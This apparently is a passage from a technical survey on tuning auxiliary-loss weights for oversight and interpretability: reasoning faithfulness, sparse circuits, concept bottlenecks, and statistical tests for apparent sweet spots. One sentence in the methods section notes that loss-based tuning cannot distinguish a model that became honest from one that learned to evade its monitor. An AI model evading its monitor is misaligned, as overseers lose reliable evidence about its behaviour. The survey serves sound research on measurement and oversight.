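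In *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems*, Seddik and Fard (2026) adapted both losses to a system in which three small language models pass hidden states to one another. Training changed only the links between the models. The scores below are for competition mathematics (MATH500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and medical examination questions (MedQA).

| Auxiliary loss | Weight | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond | MedQA |
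|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.1% | 24.9% | 28.9% |
| CODI | 1 | 76.2% | 26.4% | 28.9% |
| CODI | 10 | 76.9% | 24.2% | 28.9% |
| CODI | 20 | 76.9% | 28.8% | 27.3% |
| SIM-CoT | 0.3 | 76.7% | 26.9% | 28.9% |
| SIM-CoT | 1 | 74.9% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| SIM-CoT | 3 | 76.4% | 27.0% | 29.0% |

Every weight raised mathematics scores by 4 to 6 points, and the choice of weight made little difference. Seddik and Fard describe the variation on the larger benchmarks as less than a point, but it is sometimes somewhat larger, such as 4.6 points for CODI on GPQA-Diamond. That test has only 198 questions, so the gap is about nine answers. The scores also fall and then rise as the weight increases, so the variation looks like chance.

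The flat curves don't show how small a weight would have been enough, because the smallest CODI weight tested was 1. They also come from models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. In a system of models with 3 to 4 billion, CODI at a weight of 20 raised average accuracy by only 0.1 points, and SIM-CoT at 0.3 lowered it by 4.4, so a weight that seems safe on a small system may not be safe on a larger one.

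Seddik and Fard's method includes a loss that trains the receiving model to predict the same text from the hidden states as from the written reasoning. They tested four weights for this loss in both systems.

| Weight | Change in average accuracy, smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +3.0 points | +2.2 points |
| 0.3 | +3.8 | +0.7 |
| 1 | +2.7 | +1.8 |
| 3 | +2.4 | +2.2 |

A weight of 0.3 looked best for the smaller models but was the worst of the four weights for the larger ones. The typical standard error of these averages was 0.7 points, so neither pattern is reliable. The safest reading is that the loss helped at every weight.

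None of the sweeps in these tables measures faithfulness, which here means that the hidden states contain the reasoning that produces the answer. A system could reach 76.9% on MATH500 even if they don't, because the last model also sees the question and can solve many problems alone. Seddik and Fard examined what the hidden states contained under their own losses. When decoded into words, the states contained more of the sending model's plan, relative to its prompt, than they did without an auxiliary loss. They checked only representative runs, not the full range of weights, so their results don't show how faithfulness changes with the weight. To measure that, a researcher could alter a step in the hidden reasoning at each weight and count how often the answer changes to match.

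## Weight sweeps for making models easier to interpret

Rationale matching uses human annotations as its target, but there is no agreed measure of how well a person can understand a network. Researchers rely on proxies, such as the number of connections involved in a task, and the penalty often acts on something close to the proxy. A steady improvement in the proxy score may therefore be weak evidence that the model has become easier to understand.

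Three approaches have been tested in enough detail to compare their effects on task performance. The first forces most of a model's parameters to zero, so that fewer connections remain to trace. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classes this as interpretability by design, in contrast to methods that analyse a finished model. The second makes predictions pass through concepts or sentences that people can read. The third rewards a reasoning model for keeping its written reasoning readable.

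### Forcing most parameters to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. The "weights" in the title are the model's parameters, not the λ that multiplies an auxiliary loss. Nearly every parameter in an ordinary, dense model is nonzero, while only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in their sparsest models.

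This method lets a developer choose the amount of sparsity directly, instead of through a penalty weighted by λ. After every training step, the researchers kept the largest entries in each parameter matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept over the first half of training. The developer therefore doesn't have to guess how strongly a penalty will push against the task loss.

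They also tried a penalty on the number of nonzero parameters in a toy language task. When the penalty was strong, the model often switched off all its parameters and stopped learning, so they had to set a minimum number of nonzero parameters. Even then, the loss was slightly higher than with the hard limit at every level of sparsity.

To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a string. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could do it alone:

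1. They attached an on/off switch to every node, meaning a single neuron or channel. A node that is off stays fixed at its average activity over the training data.
2. They trained the switches to minimise the task loss plus a weight times the number of nodes left on.
3. They adjusted the number of nodes until the circuit just reached a task loss of 0.15.

The score is the number of edges in the circuit, averaged over tasks, where an edge is a nonzero parameter connecting two nodes. The search has its own auxiliary weight, which the researchers retuned for each model and task. A badly chosen weight makes the search less efficient, but every circuit must still reach the same loss.

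At comparable pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Part of the reduction in edge count follows automatically from the constraint. Ten nodes that all feed ten others have 100 edges in a dense model, but in a sparse model they have only the edges that remain after training. The reduction could still have been smaller, since a sparse model might have needed many more nodes for the same job.

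Better evidence comes from three circuits that the researchers worked out by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in an early layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

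Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. If that account is right, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting behavior on new inputs is a much more independent test of the account than counting the circuit's edges.

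### Sparsity, model size and a second measure

With total size fixed, greater sparsity made circuits smaller but raised the pretraining loss, so no level of sparsity was best for both. Larger models improved this trade-off. When the researchers enlarged a model but kept the same number of nonzero parameters, both its loss and its circuits improved, presumably because training could choose among more connections. They have not managed to preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

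Other settings had different effects. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made circuits larger. An intermediate limit on how many nodes could be active at once gave the best frontier. Most of the models allowed one node in four to be active.

A second measure of interpretability gave the opposite result. The researchers replaced each node's activity with one of two values and checked how well the circuit still worked, since a node that is either on or off is easier to explain. At a fixed total size, models with more nonzero parameters generally did better on this test, although the results were very noisy. A developer's conclusion about sparsity could therefore depend on which measure they used.

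### Whether single parameters can be explained

A more independent test is whether the nonzero parameters are individually interpretable. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one parameter at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python rules describing those places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

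To score a rule, they removed the parameter everywhere except where the rule applied. For a good rule, this recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, and keeping the parameter only where the rule does not apply recovers at most 25%. The rule must also apply to no more than half of the text, which excludes trivial rules. The last column below counts only parameters whose rules held up reliably over ten new samples of text.

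| Model | Explained on the original text | Explained reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The sparse model's advantage is less than twofold on the original text but more than sixfold on new text, because most of the dense model's apparent explanations did not generalise.

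This supports the claim that sparsity helps, but most of the surviving parameters remain unexplained. A rule also describes only when a parameter matters, not what it computes. The choice of language model changed the percentages by up to about 30 points but did not change the ranking. Both sparse models had roughly 98% to 99% of their parameters at zero, so the test cannot show how the explained share changes with sparsity.

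A readable circuit is faithful if it shows how the full model does the task. Drori, who trained the two story models, warns in the title of a 2026 post that such circuits "may be interpretable yet unfaithful". Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fall short of a stricter test, in which the supposedly irrelevant nodes take values from random training text instead of staying at their averages.

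The largest drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a block save them little work. The comparison at equal pretraining loss leaves out this extra compute. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models to match the most capable models, and suggest using them to study narrow behaviours such as deception or to help explain existing dense models.

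### Predictions through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts that people can name, such as "black wings", and then predicts the answer from that list. A user can correct a wrong concept and see the answer change. Training usually minimises

L = −log p(correct answer) + λ · Σⱼ −log p(correct label for concept j)

The second term is the concept loss. A concept adds 0.11 to the sum if the model assigns its correct label a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if the probability is 0.5.

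*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) adapts this loss to use the relationships between concepts. The model sorts images into groups with typical combinations of concepts, so correcting one concept also updates the others. Park varied the weight λ on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with 143 concepts and three random seeds per value.

| λ | Answer accuracy | Concept accuracy | Calibration error | Average accuracy during corrections |
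|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75.0% | 86.11% | 5.6 | 85.1% |
| 0.3 | 74.2% | 86.45% | 1.3 | 84.9% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 86.48% | 6.3 | 84.5% |
| 3 | 69.3% | 86.40% | 9.4 | 84.2% |

Raising λ from 0.1 to 3 lowered answer accuracy by almost six points. Concept accuracy hardly changed, except that it was slightly lower at the lowest weight, where the model got one more concept wrong for every two images. Raising λ from 0.3 to 1 lowered answer accuracy by three points and improved concept accuracy by no more than the noise.

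The size of the weighted concept loss relative to the answer loss helps explain why the concept column is so flat. On test images at λ = 1, the concept loss was 33.2 and the answer loss 0.85, so the weighted concept loss was about 39 times as large. At λ = 0.1 it was still more than four times as large. Ross and colleagues' rule, which makes the two terms about equal, would give a λ near 0.02, well below anything in the sweep, so all four weights look heavy by this rough measure.

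Calibration error, the gap between the model's confidence in its answers and how often they are right, was lowest at an intermediate weight of 0.3. The difference was far larger than the variation between seeds.

These results don't establish which model is easiest to interpret. Concept accuracy measures, on new images, the same thing the concept loss trains, and the labels came from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, instead of from people. The last column is more informative because it shows whether the classifier makes good use of true concepts. It gives the average answer accuracy as a simulated user corrects the concepts one by one, starting with the least certain. Smaller weights did slightly better on this measure too, although part of their lead comes from starting with more accurate answers.

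The main danger of a small λ is leakage, where the predicted concepts carry information about the answer that their names do not describe. Park tested for this by retraining models on concept labels shuffled between images. A model that works only through the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing. On CIFAR-100, Park's model fell to 1% accuracy, which is chance for 100 classes, while an older design that passes continuous concept scores to its classifier still reached 65%. But Park did not repeat the test across values of λ, so the sweep does not show whether accuracy at λ = 0.1 came partly from leakage.

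### Explanations written as sentences

*Explanation Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi and Nishida, 2024) replaces the fixed list of concepts with a sentence that the model writes to describe the image. A classifier then uses this description. The auxiliary loss keeps the descriptions close to captions from a frozen copy of BLIP, the captioning model that training starts from. Without this loss, descriptions collapsed into strings such as "when when when".

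The sweep used photographs of cars. Relevance is the similarity between image and description, as measured by CLIP. Perplexity measures how poorly GPT-2, an older language model, predicts the text, so lower values mean more natural text.

| λ | Accuracy | Relevance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.6% | 0.479 | 415 |
| 0.01 | 89.2% | 0.716 | 163 |
| 0.1 | 89.5% | 0.717 | 145 |
| 0.3 | 89.1% | 0.715 | 139 |
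| 0.5 | 88.6% | 0.717 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 87.6% | 0.716 | 132 |
| 1.0 | 87.6% | 0.714 | 127 |

Accuracy peaks at λ = 0.1, but the text keeps becoming more natural at higher weights, so the best weight depends on whether accuracy or naturalness matters more. The evidence that some penalty helps is convincing. Adding it at λ = 0.1 raised accuracy from 62% to 81% on photographs of birds, and it also helped on the two other datasets.

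The decline at higher weights is less certain, because the sweep has no error bars. The paper's tables give accuracies of 88.7%, 89.5% and 90.5% on the car photographs for what appear to be the same settings. That spread is about as large as the drop in accuracy from λ = 0.1 to λ = 1.

CLIP and GPT-2 were not used in the training loss, so these scores are more independent than concept accuracy. But the penalty pushes the descriptions toward something close to natural text, and neither score measures whether the classifier relies on the description. At λ = 0, the model classified almost 87% of cars correctly with descriptions that had lost most of their connection to the image.

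This is possible because the classifier also sees the image. When Yamaguchi and Nishida replaced the bird descriptions with random words, accuracy fell from 81% to 44%, so the text mattered, but 44% is far above chance for 200 species. In a version for cars, a classifier that saw only the text reached 27.6%, compared with 89.5% for one that saw both the text and the image. The explanations evidently lacked most of the information behind the answers. The text-only version reached about 87% when a larger vision-language model replaced BLIP, so the gap is not inevitable. Yamaguchi and Nishida did not run these checks at different weights.

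### A claimed sweet spot at λ = 0.6

Diederich (2025), in *AILA*, reports that an intermediate penalty gives a two-layer language model with about 23 million parameters both the best performance and better interpretability. The penalty is meant to concentrate the model's attention within blocks of five neighbouring words. The main measure of interpretability is attention entropy, which is lower when attention falls on fewer positions. Perplexities below are means over three seeds, with standard deviations.

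| λ | Perplexity | Next-word accuracy | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.66 ± 0.12 | 84.1% | 7.18 bits |
| 0.4 | 4.67 ± 0.11 | 84.9% | 7.17 bits |
| 0.6 | 4.65 ± 0.09 | 84.7% | 7.14 bits |
| 0.8 | 9.81 ± 0.39 | 76.6% | 7.01 bits |
| 1.0 | 8.51 ± 0.24 | 79.4% | 5.36 bits |

The data do not support singling out one weight as best. Perplexity at 0.6 is only 0.01 better than with no penalty, about a tenth of the standard deviation, and accuracy is higher at 0.4. The gain in interpretability is also slight, since a fall from 7.18 to 7.14 bits means attention covers about 3% fewer positions. Even a large fall would be weak evidence that the model is easier to understand, because the penalty targets concentration directly and the five-word blocks have no particular meaning.

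The apparent loss in performance from a heavy penalty is also doubtful. According to the paper, early stopping applied once validation perplexity dropped below 10, so the values of 8.51 and 9.81 may reflect when training stopped rather than how good the models could have become.

A more basic problem is that the reported entropies are too high for the setup described. Diederich gives the sequence length as 64 tokens, and attention over 64 positions cannot have an entropy above 6 bits. Even over the 200-token samples used for the measurement, a model that sees only the text so far could average at most about 6.2 bits. Either the entropy figures are wrong or the model could see later words, including the one it was supposed to predict. Seeing later words would explain how such a small model predicted the next word correctly 84% of the time, which much larger models do not manage on ordinary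 text.

### Rewards for readable reasoning

Reasoning models trained mainly for correct answers sometimes switch languages in the middle of their reasoning. To discourage this, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses a language-consistency reward, which grows with the share of words in the intended language. The paper compares training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without this reward. Language consistency gradually deteriorated without the reward and stayed stable with it. The reward left mathematics performance about the same and made coding performance slightly worse.

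The developers accepted this drop in performance because people prefer the more readable output. The comparison has only two settings, on and off, so it does not show whether a smaller reward would have kept the language consistent without affecting coding performance. The training rewards language consistency, which makes the reasoning easier to read, but a model can write consistent English that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

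The reward may influence training more than its size suggests, because the developers used GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group of responses to the same problem. If the responses are all right or all wrong, a few foreign words can produce as strong a correction as a wrong answer would in a mixed group.

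## Whether sweet spots are common across published sweeps

Papers that introduce an auxiliary loss often include a small sweep to justify the chosen weight. Five such papers from 2026 are a useful comparison for the oversight sweeps above, because their auxiliary losses were added mainly to improve task performance. The five are not a representative sample, so the share of them with a peak is not an estimate of how common sweet spots are.

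*Relational Over-Regularization* (Park and Kim, 2026) trains a detector of AI-generated text with an auxiliary loss that makes it also name the source of each text. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to predict its likely mistakes before it attempts a task. *ORCA* (Hemmat, Sanian and colleagues, 2026) trains an image generator with a loss that pulls its internal activity towards the features of a separate vision model.

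*Semantic Motion Anchors* (Suresh, Abootorabi and colleagues, 2026) matches speech with the gestures that accompany it. Its three auxiliary losses tie a gesture's motion to a description of its physical form, the speech to a description of the gesture's intent, and the two descriptions to each other. The fifth paper is Shitara and Ochiai's sign-language study.

| Task and auxiliary loss | Weights | Runs per weight | Result | Shape |
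|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text detection | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 1 | 10 | Accuracy 96.25%, 96.95%, 97.02%, 97.19%, 97.22% | Rises, then levels off |
| Predicting mistakes | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 | Not stated | Average score 63.5, 63.7, 64.2, 64.2 | Nearly flat |
| Image generation | Several around 1 | 1 | Image error lowest at 1 | U-shaped |
| Gestures, physical form | Several around 0.03 | Not stated | Best at 0.01 to 0.05 | Peak |
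| Gestures, intent | Several around 0.15 | Not stated | Best at 0.10 to 0.15 | Peak |
| Gestures, link between descriptions | Several around 0.02 | Not stated | Best at 0.02 | Peak |
| Sign language, only auxiliary loss | 0, 0.166, 2.508, 25 | 1 | Word errors 24.8%, 24.8%, 23.4%, 26.7% | U-shaped |
| Sign language, alongside others | 0, 1, 10, 25 | 1 | Word errors 21.1%, 21.4%, 21.8%, 23.8% | Worsens throughout |

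Five of the eight curves have their best point at an intermediate weight. That count means little until chance is taken into account.

### How often chance produces a peak

If the scores of five weights differ only by chance, each weight is equally likely to score best, so the best score falls on one of the three interior weights 60% of the time. On average, the best score exceeds the mean of the five by about 1.16 times the standard deviation of a single weight's score. The table extends the calculation to other grids.

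| Number of weights | Best score is in the interior | Average lead of the best score | Scores rise to one interior peak, then fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 0.85 standard deviations | 33% |
| 5 | 60% | 1.16 | 12% |
| 7 | 71% | 1.35 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 80% | 1.54 | 0.01% |

The values in the last column are much smaller for long grids because they depend on the order of all the scores. Five scores have 120 possible orders, and only 14 of those rise to a single interior peak and then fall. A smooth hump over seven weights is therefore fairly good evidence of a sweet spot even without repeated runs, but the position of the highest score alone is almost no evidence.

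Averaging several runs at each weight does not change the 60%, but it shrinks the lead. With ten runs per weight, the best of five equally good weights leads by about 0.37 standard deviations of a single run.

### Four of the papers compared with their own noise

Hemmat and colleagues trained each configuration once. They measured FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. Two runs with the same nominal settings scored 16.76 and 17.32, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.4. If five weights were equally good, the best score would then beat the average by nearly 0.5 by chance. They describe "a clean optimum" at a weight of 1, but also say that results were robust over roughly a tenfold range around it. The second description seems safer, and it still gives a reason to avoid very small and very large weights. The sweep also stopped at 50,000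 training steps, a quarter as long as the best run on the same model, so the best weight for a full run could be different.

The gesture study has a better check, a separate comparison with seven seeds. Suresh and colleagues measured retrieval by mean reciprocal rank, which scores each search as 100 divided by the rank of the right answer. The full method averaged 51.65 points, and a version that kept the intent loss but set the other two weights to zero averaged 51.74. Two of the three reported peaks therefore have no measurable advantage over leaving those losses out, at least when both are removed together.

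Removing the intent loss as well lowered the score to 47.73 points, so the loss did help. But replacing the descriptions with random vectors still gave a score of 50.62, which preserved about three quarters of the full method's gain. Most of the improvement therefore came from having an extra matching task of any kind, just as random rationales helped in visual question answering.

The physical-form loss may still be useful for something the sweep did not measure. When a description of a gesture's form from one dataset was used to search for motion in another, the full model scored about 1.2 points higher on ranking the results than the model with only the intent loss. A developer who tuned the weight on the original dataset alone could reasonably set it to zero and lose that benefit.

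Zhang and colleagues found that the weight traded mathematics against code. All the scores are percentages.

| Weight | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Code | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 68.8 | 62.5 | 52.5 | 63.5 |
| 0.01 | 63.3 | 61.7 | 57.3 | 63.7 |
| 0.1 | 70.0 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 64.2 |
| 1 | 72.1 | 65.8 | 48.8 | 64.2 |

At a weight of 0.01, the code score peaks and both mathematics scores dip. One unusual training run could explain all three changes. Without that row, the mathematics scores still rise and the code score still falls as the weight increases, but each changes by only 3 or 4 points over a thousandfold range of weights. A single problem on either AIME is worth 3.3 points. A trade-off between mathematics and code is plausible, but there is little data to support it.

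The flat average doesn't show that the auxiliary loss helps, because the sweep has no run at zero weight and the curve would also be flat if the loss did nothing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the loss helps at every weight because each average far exceeds the untrained model's 39.3, but all of these runs also had another training objective, which could explain the gains. A separate comparison with the loss removed does suggest a benefit of 3.3 points on AIME 2026.

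Park and Kim have the best data of the four, with ten runs at every weight. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.1 increases accuracy by 0.70 points, more than four times the standard error. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds only 0.03 points, about a third of the standard error. The paper also reports the average accuracy of its default setup four times, and those figures range from 97.14% to 97.23%, a wider spread than the 0.03-point gain. The auxiliary loss clearly helps, and any weight from 0.5 to 1 seems equally good.

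The loss was meant to stop the detector from relying on quirks of particular language models, but the sweep measured accuracy only on text from models represented in the training data. The finished detector missed 62% of the text written by GPT-5, which was not represented, and the sweep does not show whether a different weight would have done better.

### Equal weights, unequal pressure

Shitara and Ochiai studied models that turn a video of signing into a list of glosses, the written labels for individual signs. The training data give the order of the glosses but not when each sign begins. The standard loss adds up the probabilities of all possible alignments, so it never assigns a frame to a particular gloss.

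The added classifier labels individual frames. Its training labels come from a rule meant to spread each sentence's glosses evenly over the video. Many of these labels are wrong because real signs vary in length and the rule places boundaries too late. In a video with 180 frames and 12 glosses, the rule gives 49% of frames a different gloss than an exactly equal split would.

The researchers compared ordinary cross-entropy with two losses that reduce the influence of wrong labels, generalized cross-entropy (GCE) and symmetric cross-entropy (SCE). They gave all three a weight of 25, which they took from another loss in VAC, one of the models. The figures are word error rates, which count wrong, missing and extra glosses.

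| Auxiliary loss at λ = 25 | VAC, three seeds | CorrNet | SlowFastSign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 21.6% | 20.2% |
| Cross-entropy | 26.5% | 24.5% | 22.7% |
| GCE | 23.9% | 21.3% | 20.5% |
| SCE | 23.5% | 21.7% | 21.0% |

The three losses produce gradients of very different sizes, so the results may not mean that the bad labels hurt the models and the more tolerant losses repaired the damage. At the start of training, when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over 1,296 classes, the gradient on the correct class's score is 0.999 for cross-entropy, 0.0066 for GCE and 0.100 for SCE. Multiplying by 25 gives initial gradients of 25, 0.17 and 2.5.

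Shitara and Ochiai therefore retrained VAC with smaller cross-entropy weights that matched the initial pressure of the other losses.

| Initial pressure | Cross-entropy | Other loss at λ = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.8% | – |
| 0.17 | 24.8% | 23.9% (GCE) |
| 2.5 | 23.4% | 23.0% (SCE) |
| 25 | 26.7% | – |

GCE had seemed 2.8 points better than cross-entropy at a weight of 25, and SCE 3.7 points better. At equal initial pressure, the gaps shrink to 0.9 and 0.4 points, about as large as the variation between runs. Ordinary cross-entropy at a lower weight therefore achieves most of the apparent advantage of the tolerant losses.

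The match holds only at the beginning. GCE's gradient equals that of cross-entropy multiplied by p^0.7, where p is the probability of the labelled class. Cross-entropy's gradient is therefore about 150 times as large as GCE's when p is 1/1,296, but only 1.6 times as large when p reaches 0.5.

The cross-entropy column appears to have a sweet spot at a weight of 2.5, but the evidence that a higher weight hurts is stronger than the evidence that 2.5 is better than 0. The standard deviation between VAC runs was about 0.7 to 0.8 points, so a difference between two single runs has a standard error of roughly 1 point. The 3.3-point increase from 2.5 to 25 is well beyond that, and a weight of 25 also did harm in all three models. The 1.4-point improvement from 0 to 2.5 could be due to chance.

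A second sweep kept VAC's own auxiliary losses and added the new one at weights of 1, 10 and 25. Results with cross-entropy got steadily worse as the weight rose, while GCE did best at 25 and SCE at 10. The table lists all nine runs by initial pressure, the weight multiplied by the gradients above.

| Initial pressure | Loss and weight | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 21.1% |
| 0.007 | GCE, 1 | 21.6% |
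| 0.07 | GCE, 10 | 22.0% |
| 0.1 | SCE, 1 | 21.8% |
| 0.17 | GCE, 25 | 21.3% |
| 1 | Cross-entropy, 1 | 21.4% |
| 1 | SCE, 10 | 21.4% |
| 2.5 | SCE, 25 | 21.8% |
| 10 | Cross-entropy, 10 | 21.8% |
| 25 | Cross-entropy, 25 | 23.8% |

The three curves seemed different but now look like a single curve that is roughly flat up to a pressure of 10 and worse at 25. The researchers never tested GCE's apparent tolerance of high weights at a pressure where cross-entropy failed. SCE's apparent sweet spot at a weight of 10 is no better than using no extra loss. Each result comes from a single run, so there may be small differences within the flat part, but the results give no reason to prefer one loss over another for its tolerance of high weights.

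### Narrow grids and selective reporting

A sweep can stop before the weight is large enough to do harm, as GCE's did. In the text-detection sweep, accuracy was highest at the largest weight tested, and Park and Kim suggest that the two objectives are complementary at this scale. That may be right within the range tested, but a weight of 10 could still lower accuracy. A sweep can also omit zero, like the one for predicting mistakes, and then its best weight may be no better than leaving the loss out.

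Extending the grid is sensible when the best score lies at an edge, but it introduces its own bias. A developer who extends the grid until the best score is no longer at an edge will always end up with an interior peak, even if the weight makes no difference. The published table would show the peak but not how many times the developer extended the grid.

Developers may also choose which outcome to report after seeing the results. With five equally good weights and three unrelated outcomes, there is a 94% chance that at least one outcome is best at a weight other than the lowest or highest. Real outcomes are usually related, which lowers this chance, but developers can still choose among them. In the image study, FID was best when the auxiliary loss used 64 dimensions of the vision model's features, while a test of whether images matched their captions kept improving up to 128. Reporting only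 FID would have shown a simple peak. The researchers adopted 64 as a compromise and reported both results, so readers can judge that choice.

These tables are also biased because authors publish them to defend a default, and a referee may ask why they didn't change a default that does badly. The default had the best score in the text-detection and image sweeps. Successful tuning would produce this result, but so would picking the luckiest of several equally good weights and then printing the same runs as evidence. Zhang and colleagues are an exception, since they kept a default of 0.01 although two other weights had higher averages.

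### Tests for a sweet spot

The most basic remedy is to train with several seeds at each weight. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs roughly 16·σ²/δ² runs per weight, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With σ = 0.8 points, as in the sign-language study, that is five or six runs for a difference of 1.4 points and 64 runs for a difference of 0.4. Many sweeps therefore have too few runs to confirm the small differences they report. Using the same seed at every weight does not remove the noise. Shitara and Ochiai saw accuracy change by up to 9.4 points between runs with the same seed and settings, because they did not force the GPU to do its arithmetic in a fixed order.

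A finer grid makes it easier to tell a real sweet spot from luck, because a real peak should usually raise the scores of neighbouring weights too. When adjacent weights differ by a factor of ten, a sweet spot may be a single point, and one lucky run can produce the same pattern. Adding weights between the best one and its neighbours makes such a false peak much less likely, as the table of chance results shows.

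The best run in a sweep also tends to overstate how good its setting is, because it won partly by luck. This is often called the winner's curse, and fresh runs at the chosen setting correct for it. Shitara and Ochiai did such runs and left the original search runs out of their averages. In their search for the best version of SCE for continuous signing, the best of six had a validation error of 21.6%, while three fresh seeds averaged 22.6%.

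The correction was larger in a related experiment on recognising single signs, in which the researchers deliberately mislabelled 20% of the training examples. The best of three GCE settings reached 54.3% accuracy in the search, but three fresh runs of that setting averaged 46.2%, and the best reached 51.1%. Another loss improved from 40.3% to 44.8% on retraining, so one repeat isn't enough to measure the bias.

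A common statistical test for a U-shaped relation fits a quadratic curve and checks whether its curvature is significant. Every quadratic has a turning point, so the fitted curve can peak and fall where the data only level off. For example, a quadratic fitted to the five text-detection averages peaks at a weight of about 0.71, with a predicted accuracy of 97.35% that falls to 97.20% at a weight of 1, but no measured score declines anywhere in the sweep.

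The behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn proposed the two-lines test in 2018 to avoid this problem. It splits the data at a breakpoint and fits a straight line to each side. The relation counts as U-shaped, or as an inverted U, only if the slopes have opposite signs and each is statistically significant. An algorithm places the breakpoint to improve the chance of detecting the weaker slope.

The full test needs more data than most sweeps contain, but a developer can apply the same logic with three weights. They can choose a candidate weight from an initial sweep, then run several fresh seeds at zero, at the candidate and at a much higher weight. The candidate is a sweet spot only if it beats both other weights. Because both comparisons must succeed, the developer doesn't need to correct for making two of them.

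None of the five papers has repeated runs on both sides of a peak. The text-detection study establishes a rise but doesn't establish a fall. In the gesture study, the benefit of the intent loss is supported by seven seeds, but the decline at higher weights comes from curves with no stated number of seeds. The sign-language study establishes the harm at a weight of 25, but the benefit at 2.5 comes from one run. Among the oversight sweeps, Park's concept bottleneck results come closer to establishing a sweet spot, because three seeds at each weight support the dip in calibration error.

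## Methods for setting the weight

Training a large model many times at different weights is often too expensive, so developers also use methods that adjust the weight during training or estimate its effect afterwards. Some of these methods use only the losses or their gradients. They cannot distinguish a model that became honest from one that learned to evade its monitor, because the monitor's score falls in both cases. Others use separate measurements of the target property.

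| Method | What the developer must supply | Does it use the target property? |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of fixed weights | A training run for each weight | Yes, if the developer measures it in each model |
| Limit on the auxiliary loss, or on KL | The limit | Only if measurements of it determine the limit |
| Automatic balancing | Nothing beyond the losses | No |
| Weights learned from held-out data | Held-out examples of the task | Not if those examples measure only the task |
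| Calibration | Responses with true-reward scores | Yes |
| Decoding-time realignment | One trained model and its reference | Only when the developer evaluates the outputs |

### Grids and frontier plots

A grid of weights should usually be logarithmic, with each weight a fixed multiple of the one before, because developers seldom know even the right order of magnitude. The weights 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 cover a ten-thousandfold range in five runs. If five weights were evenly spaced over the same range, four of them would be 2.5 or higher. A logarithmic grid can't include zero, so developers have to add a run with zero weight separately.

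The developer then plots task performance against the target property to find the trade-off frontier. If two neighbouring points on the frontier are far apart, a weight between the two that produced them may give a useful compromise. For example, if those weights are 0.1 and 1, the developer can try their logarithmic midpoint, about 0.32. If the results keep jumping between the same two extremes even with a finer grid, the frontier may have an inward dent there, in which case no fixed weight will produce the compromise. This dent corresponds to the outward bulge in the earlier graph of losses, where lower values were better.

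A developer who needs a particular level of the property can repeatedly halve the interval of candidate weights instead of running a full grid. Ramirez and colleagues describe a search for a network with half its parameters at zero, which took two runs to bracket the target and five more to reach it. A grid needs many more runs when there are several auxiliary terms, since trying five weights for each of three terms takes 125 runs.

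### Limits instead of weights

A constraint replaces the weight with a limit. Training minimises the task loss while keeping the auxiliary loss at or below a level ε that the developer chooses. The weight becomes a variable, called a multiplier, which training updates at each step:

new λ = max(0, λ + η · (L_aux − ε))

The step size η sets how fast the multiplier λ changes. Suppose the limit ε is 0.20, η = 1 and λ starts at 0. If the auxiliary loss is 0.50, it exceeds the limit by 0.30, so λ rises to 0.30. The model then takes a training step at that weight. If the auxiliary loss falls to 0.15, which is 0.05 below the limit, λ drops to 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. Real updates are usually much smaller. The multiplier settles only when the auxiliary loss equals the limit, or when λ is 0 and the model already meets the limit. With η = 0, the method becomes an ordinary fixed penalty.

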